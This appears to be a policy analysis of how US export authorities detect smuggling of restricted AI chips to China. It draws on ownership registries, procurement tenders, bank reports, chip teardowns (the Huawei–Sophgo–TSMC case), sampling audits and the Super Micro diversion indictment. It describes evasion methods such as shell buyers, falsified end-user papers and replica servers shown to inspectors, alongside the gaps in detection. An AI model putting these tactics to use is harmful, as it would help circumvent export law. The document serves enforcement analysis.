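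Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but AsiaOne reports that only $844,555 of cash went to investing activities that year. Megaspeed probably bought most of its hardware on credit, or recorded it as something other than an investment. If it bought on credit, its creditors may be a better clue to who is behind the company than its list of directors.

Personal links can also lead investigators to a particular data center. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). This is a good reason to investigate where the chips came from, but Huang's connection to the site doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

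### Why the parent's headquarters matters

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 worldwide license requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) presents this as a clarification. The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 had moved the 2023 requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, companies began asking whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

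Officials reportedly spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had opened a loophole. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) puts the gap at 18 months, although the period it describes, May 2025 to May 2026, is about a year. Nobody has published a good count of the chips involved. A single source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays this claim but refers to chips in its headline and servers in its text, an eightfold difference if each server holds eight chips.

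The guidance makes ownership records more valuable because sellers can no longer excuse a failure to check who owns a buyer. These records can also spare BIS the hardest part of an investigation, which is showing that the chips were sent elsewhere or that someone lied about their use. BIS generally has to show this when a Malaysian buyer has no Chinese parent. An unlicensed sale to a buyer with a Chinese parent is itself a violation, even if the chips are still in Malaysia, so an ownership chart and an invoice could provide most of the evidence for a civil case.

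The guidance sets no ownership threshold for identifying a company's ultimate parent, so the parent's identity can be disputed when several investors hold stakes. It also allows genuine data-center operators to keep using the chips they have, so finding a Chinese parent now is more likely to stop future sales than to shut down a data center.

Ownership still matters in Malaysia and the other four countries where most buyers now need a license, because BIS has to decide whether to approve each sale and check whether buyers that claim to be US-owned really are. BIS also requires companies applying to send H200s to China to list certain remote users, including those whose ultimate parent is in China.

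Sellers can buy software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective. They think the checks work well before an export but can't serve as ongoing monitoring. A buyer that is a front company may also change hands after the sale.

Another rule could make these searches more important. In September 2025, BIS extended its controls to affiliates of certain companies on its lists, so sellers would have to check for listed owners as well as listed names. Kharon, which sells risk data, reported in May 2026 that the rule's future depended on talks between the American and Chinese presidents.

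### Closed and slow registries

Commercial databases mostly repackage what registries publish, so they have the same gaps. Singapore keeps a central register of the people who control its companies, but only public agencies there can read it. BIS could ask the Singaporean police, with whom it has already worked on Megaspeed, for the entry on Swiftdata, but it could not buy the entry from a vendor. US records also have a gap, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US from reporting their beneficial owners. This makes it harder to spot an American front company buying chips for a data center in Malaysia.

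Company accounts also become available late. In November 2026, the newest Megaspeed accounts that AsiaOne cited were for 2024, the year Megaspeed's assets grew to $3 billion. An investigator relying on accounts would have noticed this growth long after the servers were delivered.

Chinese companies may also be growing less open. A lawyer told Kharon that until recently, exporters could require Chinese distributors to give the full names of their customers. Beijing has since told businesses to ignore US sanctions, and the lawyer expects fewer distributors to cooperate.

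### What Chinese buyers publish

Chinese universities and public institutes publish notices that list what they want to buy, who won the contract and often the price. These notices identify the end user, which Malaysian customs records usually can't do.

For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS examined Chinese contracts dated from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 per chip. The sellers were often regional resellers not authorized by Nvidia, and the chips were often buried in large orders for many products. The state-owned China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for instance, bought four A100s from Unigroup Guoxin, a subsidiary of the state-linked Tsinghua Unigroup, according to corporate records.

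The academy's purchase is the clearest of the four examples that C4ADS published. Another is a tender for two A800s that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, so it is evidence only that the university wanted the chips. The remaining two list networking equipment and a facial recognition server without naming a restricted AI chip.

Military tenders show the same demand over a longer period. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 procurement records for WireScreen and mapped a network of 374 companies and institutions. Chinese military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for A100s and A800s, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Some bidders had only one employee. The records do not show whether the chips arrived.

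Whether a purchase is evidence of smuggling depends partly on the chip model. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 in China until October 2023, so a reseller offering one in 2026 may have old stock. An H100 purchase is better evidence, because controls have covered that chip for almost as long as Nvidia has sold it. An H200 may now have arrived under a license. A buyer on the Entity List, however, needs a license even for a chip already lawfully in China.

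That restriction makes one recent purchase particularly awkward for BIS. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) in October 2026. Baptista (2026) reported the purchase in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* on November 11, three weeks after the date on the procurement record. The university had also rented access to restricted chips under five contracts. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying such chips in recent years.

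Three weeks is fast, but the chips were already in China by then. Baptista found scant information in the records about where the chips had come from, so BIS would have the last reseller's name but no way to compel that reseller to say where it got them. A notice published before the contract is awarded might give BIS time to warn suppliers, but Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce the winner, so the chips may well be in a Chinese warehouse by that stage.

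Comparing tender winners with Nvidia's partners may be more useful, because Nvidia can put pressure on its partners. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List. Not all of those deals were shown to include Nvidia products, but Nvidia could ask its partners what they sold.

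### How little open records catch

The trade data in the C4ADS study cover a longer period than the tenders. They include 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their average value was $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. If each shipment was one such server, the 50 shipments contained about 400 chips. Adding the 56 chips from the tenders gives around 450, or about one in a thousand of the 466,000 smuggled chips implied by Epoch AI's median estimate. The periods don't match exactly and some chips could appear in both sets, but no plausible correction would make the share large.

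C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned and its tender search covered about six months. Tender records can also miss purchases by private technology companies, which are the biggest users of AI chips in China but don't have to publish tenders. A university that rents computing power may never learn where the chips are.

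More searching would find more cases, but each one takes a lot of reading. For an earlier investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents. C4ADS also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips. A lead like this can be worth much more than the chips in the first shipment, because investigators can look up the company's other purchases. The small totals fairly measure how much smuggling can be found directly in open records, but they probably understate how useful the records are for starting an investigation.

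### What banks report

A bank may see a payment for chips before any server is moved. US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime unit, when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves crime, including evasion of export controls. FinCEN shares these reports with BIS.

In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS gave banks a code to put on reports of suspected export-control evasion involving Russia. Axelrod (2022) said the code would let BIS investigators review the relevant reports more quickly. In a later notice, FinCEN and BIS (2023) added a second code for evasion in the rest of the world and listed AI chips among the goods to watch. The notice's red flags include a buyer who pays far above the market price, a last-minute change in the route of a payment, and a company that shares an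 address or owners with one on the Entity List. A shared address is as ambiguous for a bank as it is for Bluefern's investigators, and the agencies tell banks not to rely on any single red flag.

A bank that finances a shipment may hold the contract, the export documents and the end-user statement as well as payment records. Banks must keep the documents supporting a report for five years and hand them over when FinCEN or a law enforcement agency asks.

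The Russia reports seem to have been useful. FinCEN says they described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, and that BIS used them to open investigations, support existing ones and add companies to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to Evade Russia Export Controls Highlighted in New Report* dates the reports from June 2022 to July 2023 and adds that they led to detentions and seizures of goods. The $1 billion measures activity that banks found suspicious rather than proven evasion, and neither account gives the number of cases or seizures.

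There seems to be no comparable total for AI chips. BIS said in November 2023 that it used bank reports in investigations involving advanced semiconductors. It lists its penalties, seizures and end-use checks for fiscal 2025 but does not say how many cases began with a bank.

Banks may also miss the trade behind a payment. FinCEN reviewed more than 135,000 reports linked to Chinese money laundering networks from 2020 to 2024, and only 512 cited laundering through trade, according to Global Trade Review's *US fires warning over Mexican cartels, Chinese money laundering networks*. FinCEN found other cases that involved trade but where the bank hadn't mentioned it. The rate may differ for chip smuggling, but an investigator who searches only for the export-control code will probably miss some relevant reports.

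Treasury rules generally give a bank 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after detecting it, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the buyer pays in advance and the bank files quickly, BIS could have the report before the chips leave the transit country, but they may already be gone if the bank takes the full time. The bank also has to see the right payment. When a Malaysian front company pays an American server builder in dollars, a US bank may handle the transfer, but the transfer looks like an ordinary purchase. The payment from the real buyer in China to the front company would be more revealing, but no US bank will see it if they settle in yuan through Asian banks.

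## Chip teardowns and the Huawei–Sophgo case

In a teardown, a laboratory takes a chip apart to find out who made it and how. Customs, ownership and bank records instead describe companies and their transactions. Banks's main example of what BIS was missing came from a teardown in October 2024, when the Canadian firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made part of a Huawei AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

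### How a laboratory identifies the maker

The laboratory first needs a device. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei circuit board for AI training, and ground down its processor. A processor's package contains at least one die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Large AI processors usually contain several dies, which can come from different factories.

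Analysts photograph the die, measure its area and look for markings or circuit blocks they recognize from other chips. Photographs can show that two chips share a design, but they are weak evidence of who manufactured the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* published photographs of a die from the same type of processor, the Ascend 910B, and attributed it to SMIC, China's leading foundry. The photographs showed fewer cores than in the original Ascend 910, but the designer chooses the number of cores, so the difference does little to identify the foundry.

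To identify the foundry, analysts measure the spacing of a chip's smallest repeated features, such as transistor gates and the thin ridges of silicon, called fins, that the gates cross. Each manufacturing process has its own combination of these dimensions. In a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000s, TechInsights found features too advanced for SMIC's 14-nanometer process but larger than those it had seen in 5-nanometer chips. Together with identifying marks on the die, this pointed to a 7-nanometer process at SMIC. (The nanometer figure is a label for a generation of technology and no longer corresponds to any one dimension.) TSMC also has 7-nanometer processes, but SMIC's features are spaced more widely than those of at least one TSMC version, according to eeNews Europe.

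The same measurements can show that a "new" chip is mostly an old one. According to Wccftech, when Huawei released the Kirin 9020, TechInsights found that it had the same critical dimensions as the 9000s and a die 15 percent larger than its predecessor's, and concluded that Huawei had enhanced an existing processor.

Dating a chip is harder. A die can't be older than the process used to make it, and its package may carry a code for the week of assembly, but the die can sit in a warehouse for years before anyone packages it. Heise online listed three possible explanations for the TSMC die in Huawei's processor. Huawei might have stockpiled it before the 2020 cutoff, TSMC might still be supplying Huawei directly or through another company, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. Good measurements can show that copying is unlikely, but they can't easily distinguish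 old stock from new production.

A die also doesn't show who ordered it, how it reached the buyer or how many others exist. A laboratory might open the wrong sample. If a quarter of the 910Bs on sale contained TSMC dies and the rest SMIC dies, a laboratory that opened one at random would miss the TSMC dies 75 percent of the time, and one that opened five would miss them 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). The actual share seems to have been much higher. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that every 910B and later 910C acquired by TechInsights, the US government and others had TSMC dies.

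### How the dies reached Huawei

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer founded in 2019 by Micree Zhan, who had also co-founded the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. Taiwan's economic ministry told AFP that an unnamed client, which seems almost certain to be Sophgo, was already a TSMC customer when the Huawei restrictions took effect in September 2020. Sophgo said it designed its own AI processors, so an order from it for an AI chip would not have looked strange.

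According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), signed by its chairman, John Moolenaar, Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut, as though for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company, but it was probably closer to the cloud providers that run a real business and divert some of their chips.

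Asia Times dates the TechInsights report to October 9, 2024. A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC discovered on October 11 that a customer's chips had ended up with Huawei (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). TSMC halted shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. According to an October 23 Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024), TSMC had warned the Commerce Department a couple of weeks earlier, and TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing.

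These dates are not quite consistent, because TSMC can't have first heard about the die on October 11 if TechInsights published on October 9 and had already told TSMC. TSMC may have spent the days in between working out whose order the die matched. The October 9 report may also have gone only to clients, since Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) described the teardown report as not public on October 22.

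Identifying Sophgo required TSMC as well as the teardown, because TSMC had the designs of the chips it manufactured and could match the one in Huawei's product to a chip Sophgo had ordered. Reuters named Sophgo on October 27 but could not determine how the chip had got into Huawei's product, according to The Edge Malaysia.

Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. Chinese press reports mention older links between the two companies, including a former Huawei employee who was Sophgo's legal representative until 2021. These links are weak evidence that Sophgo's order supplied Huawei, since many Chinese chip engineers and managers must have worked there. The matching design is much stronger evidence, though it doesn't show who handled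 the dies between TSMC and Huawei.

BIS evidently did not accept the denial. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of the 7-nanometer generation or newer that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

### How many dies

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's order and probably went to Huawei, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at more than 2.9 million. Government officials told CSIS the number was more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, whose headline places those deliveries in 2024. At $500 million for 2.9 million dies,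 each die cost about $170.

A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so Huawei could make about 1.45 million 910Cs if it used all 2.9 million dies for them. TrendForce rates a 910C at roughly 80 percent of an H100, which would make the dies equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. That is nearly double Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The comparison overstates what Huawei gained, because some dies will have failed in assembly and software also affects how useful a chip is. Even so, this one order may have mattered as much as the entire trade in smuggled Nvidia chips.

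### Would a subscription have helped?

Banks wants BIS to consider hiring teardown firms to detect violations earlier. The Sophgo case involved two separate delays, one before TechInsights had a sample and one before BIS heard the result.

The second delay was short. If a BIS analyst had received the report on October 9, the agency would have been two days ahead of TSMC's discovery. TechInsights may have had preliminary results before then, but subscribers don't necessarily get those. BIS would also have needed TSMC to match the die to an order, which TSMC did almost immediately anyway.

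Getting hold of the processor took far longer. Huawei released the 910B in 2022, about two years before the teardown report. Huawei published no official documentation for the chip or the board, and told the press that it had never launched the 910B, according to heise online. Huawei was reportedly selling the boards to large Chinese internet companies, which had little reason to pass one to TechInsights, a Canadian laboratory. Or perhaps TechInsights could have bought one much earlier but no client had asked for it.

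TechInsights analyzed the next generation, the 910C, faster. Huawei began mass production of the chip in the first quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. TechInsights (2025) announced on August 25 that it had completed its initial analyses, five to eight months after production began.

An estimate of how many dies an earlier teardown could have stopped needs a few assumptions:

- TSMC delivered 2.9 million dies between January 1, 2023 and October 11, 2024.
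- Huawei was assembling boards with them by mid-2023.
- TSMC would have stopped deliveries as soon as it learned of the teardown, as it apparently did in 2024.
- Huawei would not have found another way to order from TSMC.

If a laboratory had examined these boards as quickly as it later examined the 910C, it would have had results between December 2023 and March 2024, seven to ten months earlier than it did. The table shows how many dies TSMC would not have delivered, first assuming an even rate of delivery and then assuming that two million of the dies arrived in 2024.

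| Result arrives earlier by | Dies stopped, even deliveries | Dies stopped, two million delivered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 month | 130,000 | 210,000 |
| 7 months | 950,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 months | 1.4 million | 2.0 million |

A subscription that let BIS read the same report two days earlier would have stopped well under 1 percent of the dies. An early teardown might have stopped between a third and two-thirds of them. The assumed date of mid-2023 could be too early or too late, since nobody has published when the first board with a diverted die went on sale. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still using shell companies to order other chips from TSMC in 2025.

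Fewer TSMC dies would not have meant proportionally fewer AI processors, either. SMIC was increasing its own production, and by 2025 Patel and colleagues thought it could make all the dies Huawei needed. They saw high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the dies, as the tighter limit, and estimated that China had enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. But in 2024 SMIC was still struggling and Huawei had few alternatives, so losing a million TSMC dies would have set Huawei back. By October 2024 it was too late to cause that setback because, according to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had a stockpile, or die bank, that supplied it through 2024 and 2025.

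BIS would therefore get more from commissioning teardowns than from reading existing ones. It could ask a laboratory to obtain several units of each new Chinese AI processor as soon as it goes on sale and check specifically for foreign dies. This would be manageable because there are few such processors. The cost is hard to estimate because TechInsights doesn't advertise a price. For comparison, 1 percent of the wafers in the Sophgo order was worth $5 million.

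It is also unclear how much teardown evidence the government had. SemiAnalysis says the US government had acquired Ascend processors but doesn't give a date or name the agency. If another agency took one apart before October 2024 and didn't tell BIS, BIS needed better access to the government's own findings. If the government acquired the processors after that, Banks's complaint is still valid.

TSMC had the best chance of catching the diversion early. Heise online argued that TSMC always knows what it is making and would have recognized the 910B unless Huawei had extensively redesigned the original 910. That may be too confident, since a foundry handles many designs and Huawei did change this one. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China, whether or not it suspected Huawei, because the design was visibly for AI. A BIS request for TSMC's files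 on large AI orders from Chinese designers could have exposed the problem before Huawei sold any boards.

### What BIS asks of foundries now

BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. Before that, a foundry could take a designer's word about a chip's specifications, even if the designer was lying. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption in several ways, for example if BIS has approved the designer. Foundries, which are best placed to notice another case like Sophgo's, also have to send BIS quarterly reports.

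In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren described a weakness in the rule. It presumed that the chips were restricted but relied on a separate worldwide licensing requirement to control their export, and BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025. Warren warned that a foundry could again supply an unvetted intermediary in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia. Moolenaar had the same concern, though he wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and the other foundries had continued to follow the rule. There is no public evidence that another Huawei order got through this gap.

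BIS's November 2026 rule closes at least part of the gap. Singapore and Malaysia are among the five countries that now need a license for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that BIS has not approved, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A foundry can no longer assume that a customer's stated specifications are correct. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result, which could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The pause disrupts honest customers far more than a teardown program would, but a teardown can only find a die after the foundry has delivered it.

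### The penalty TSMC may face

BIS has announced no penalty against TSMC. In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more, because the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. The $1 billion figure looks like the legal maximum for the $500 million Sophgo order. Moolenaar still called the fine "potential" in his August 2026 letter, nearly two years after TSMC reported the die, although SemiAnalysis at one point wrote as though it were settled.

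Earlier settlements suggest a much smaller penalty. The disk-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or 27 percent of their value, and Bosch's penalty was half the value of its sales. The same proportions would give $135 million to $250 million for TSMC. TSMC says it is committed to complying with the law and is cooperating. It did report the problem itself, which usually lowers a penalty, but only after an outside laboratory had found the die. If the penalty is light, other foundries might also conclude that they lose little by not looking closely at a profitable order.

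### What laboratories have found since

Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had again found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, in multiple samples of Huawei's 910C. The dies could have come from a stockpile or through a new route to TSMC. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024. That is consistent with a stockpile, but Huawei could also have obtained newly made dies of the same design, so investigators would need TSMC's production records to establish when each die was made.

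The memory is even less conclusive. BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent China seven million stacks between those dates, enough for almost 900,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. A Samsung stack in a processor built in 2025 may therefore have been exported legally. It could also have arrived later through a scheme Patel and colleagues describe, in which suppliers attached memory to non-functional chips and shipped both to China.

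Laboratory analysis shows SMIC's progress more clearly. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a newer SMIC process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found it still significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometer processes. SMIC may also now make most of the dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI processor of 2026. Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend on SMIC much more heavily than the 910C did. It thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If a laboratory confirms that SMIC makes the new dies, Huawei's AI processors may contain fewer foreign ones, and other Huawei products would be better targets for teardowns. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its server processor and networking chips. Examining a few of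 these chips would test that directly.

A teardown would help much less with ordinary chip smuggling. TSMC made the Ascend dies for a customer that was hiding the real buyer, so identifying the manufacturer exposed a possible violation. With a smuggled H100, investigators already know that Nvidia designed the chip and TSMC made it. A teardown would confirm this and destroy the chip, and the investigator would still need to find out who had bought the server and where it was supposed to be.

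## Sales, serial-number and location records held by companies

The seller's files can often connect a smuggled H100 to the company that bought it, which a teardown can't do. They list who ordered a server, which serial numbers went into it and where it was sent. BIS can demand most of these records but routinely receives few. The records are also accurate only if the people who write them are honest, and prosecutors say some of those people lied in the largest known chip-smuggling case.

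### Who keeps which records

Besides the usual sale and shipping documents, the server builder records each machine's serial numbers, and the data center adds the machine to its inventory. Other records come only from later events, such as a warranty claim when a chip fails or a software activation when the owner registers the machine.

| Record | Who keeps it | How BIS gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders, invoices, end-user statements | Chip designers, server builders, distributors | On demand; some arrive with license applications |
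| Serial numbers | Chip designers, server builders | On demand |
| Shipping and receiving logs | Freight companies, warehouses, buyers | On demand, though records abroad may require another government's help |
| Warranty claims and software activations | Chip designers, server builders | On demand |
| Site inventories | Data centers | Approved data centers must keep logs and report twice a year; other buyers have no general duty to keep a log |

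BIS has the authority to compare a seller's license, invoice and shipping documents, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. The license applications and export filings BIS already receives list quantities and buyers, so they show how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many it still has.

Approved data centers are the main exception. BIS vets these companies in advance and lets them receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Other buyers must keep their transaction documents for five years, but the record-keeping rules don't mention inventory logs. A Malaysian buyer without approved status may therefore have no list of its chips to give BIS. BIS could close this gap without buying any data by changing the rules or making an inventory log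 a condition of the licenses that most Malaysian buyers now need.

Even with reports twice a year, chips that leave a data center the day after it files one could go unreported for six months. That is far too late to stop the shipment, though it could be early enough to stop further sales to a buyer who keeps ordering. The reports would also rely on the data center's own account.

A lack of warranty claims can also suggest that chips have been diverted. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a buyer running 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year, so a seller that receives no claims has good reason to ask where the chips are. The absence of claims from a buyer with 500 chips is much weaker evidence, because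 about one in ten such buyers would have no failures in a given year. Buyers may also file no claims because they use their own spares or keep the chips in storage, where they don't wear out.

Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). To apply that policy, Nvidia or a server builder has to compare the serial number on a support request with the record of the original sale. A request from Shenzhen about a chip sold to Penang would be a strong lead, and BIS could ask for a list of such requests.

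### Following a random sample of chips

A chain-of-custody check tracks an item each time it changes hands. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already use these checks, and Avellar and Grunewald propose using them for AI chips. Tracing every chip through a worldwide network of small resellers would be impractical, so the auditor would trace a random sample.

In an invented example, a Californian server builder has sold 10,000 H200s to a data center in Johor through a distributor in Singapore. The check could go like this:

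1. The builder gives the auditor the serial numbers of all 10,000 chips, and the auditor picks 74 at random.
2. The auditor compares the license, export filing, invoice and end-user statement for each chip, looking for differences in the buyer, quantity or destination.
3. The auditor checks these against the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report.
4. The auditor looks for each chip in the data center's inventory.
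5. An inspector finds the chip in its rack, reads the serial number and has the running chip prove its identity electronically.

Suppose 71 of the 74 sampled chips pass every step, and warranty records show that the builder replaced another. The remaining two left the warehouse in Singapore but never reached Johor, so the auditor calls the freight company next. Two missing chips out of 74 suggests about 270 missing out of 10,000, but the sample is small, and the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 940.

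The choice of 74 comes from a short formula. If a share p of the chips is missing, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of chips missing | Chance with 10 chips | Chance with 50 | Chance with 100 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 299 |
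| 4% | 34% | 87% | 98% | 74 |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 7 |

The 4 percent row uses a 2023 CNAS calculation of the most that smugglers might bring to China in 2025, about 4 percent of the world's AI chip production. The 37 percent row is the unexplained share of Megaspeed's imports. A sample of seven would probably be enough to detect a gap that large, even for a buyer with ten times as many chips.

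These odds apply only if the auditor draws each chip separately. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so checking eight chips from one machine gives the auditor little more information than checking one. If 4 percent of servers are missing, checking one chip in each of 48 servers has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one missing server, compared with only 22 percent for checking all eight chips in each of six servers.

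The 4 percent could also be spread unevenly across buyers. If there are 25 buyers of equal size and one has diverted everything, a sample of 74 chips from an honest buyer will contain no diverted chips. Checking one chip from each buyer would catch the dishonest one, as long as the check works. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore probably start by checking a few chips from each of many buyers, and take larger samples only from suspicious ones.

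At low diversion rates, ordinary repairs complicate an audit. With 0.45 percent of chips replaced each year, a sample of 299 has a 74 percent chance of including at least one that the seller legitimately replaced within the past year. The auditor needs the warranty records to avoid investigating these replacements.

The most important assumption is that an inspector will recognize a missing chip. If the inspector does so only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n, which assumes that each failure is independent. But an inspector who accepts one convincing replica will probably accept the next 50, so a larger sample helps very little.

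Avellar and Grunewald give document checks alone a low effectiveness rating because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They think these checks mainly help confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. They rate physical inspections much higher, but inspectors can easily end up checking only what a company declares. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

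Alternatively, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where trained staff could examine them. The deadline helps to show that the chips were already in the country but does not prove it, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. BIS would also need a registry of serial numbers and owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts such a registry first in a plan for an international agreement on chips, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits.

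### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Steven Chang, who worked for the company in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies the company only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that the three were associated with the company and that the company was not a defendant.

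Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a Southeast Asian pass-through company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. False documents named that company as the end user. When inspectors came to see the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them non-working replicas because the real ones were already in China.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified the buyer as OBON Corp. of Bangkok and named Alibaba as one of several end customers, citing people familiar with the matter. US authorities had not publicly accused either company when Quartz (2026) summarized the report in May. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment.

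Super Micro's own compliance staff were the first to hold shipments. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they stopped some orders and began audits as the buyer's purchases grew. They had the right suspicion and the right records, but two more senior colleagues, Liaw and Chang, allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

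Quartz reports that BIS later froze all shipments to the pass-through company, within days of an audit that the defendants had allegedly manipulated, and that the freeze was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment. Quartz doesn't give the date or explain what prompted BIS to act. If the audit was the August 2025 one that the Justice Department describes, the freeze came about three months after the busiest known period, late April to mid-May, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

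The timing suggests a connection with the audit. Someone at Super Micro may have warned BIS, or BIS may already have been investigating and asked for the company's records. Purchased trade data could also have contributed, but nobody has said publicly that it did.

A Commerce Department officer inspected the supposedly stored servers in December 2025, and the indictment says that Sun made false statements during the visit. BIS had apparently frozen shipments months earlier, so it presumably had concerns before the inspection. Surveillance cameras had recorded two men preparing replicas for the visit. The footage is a company-held record that was not made for export control, and it may be more persuasive in court than the invoices.

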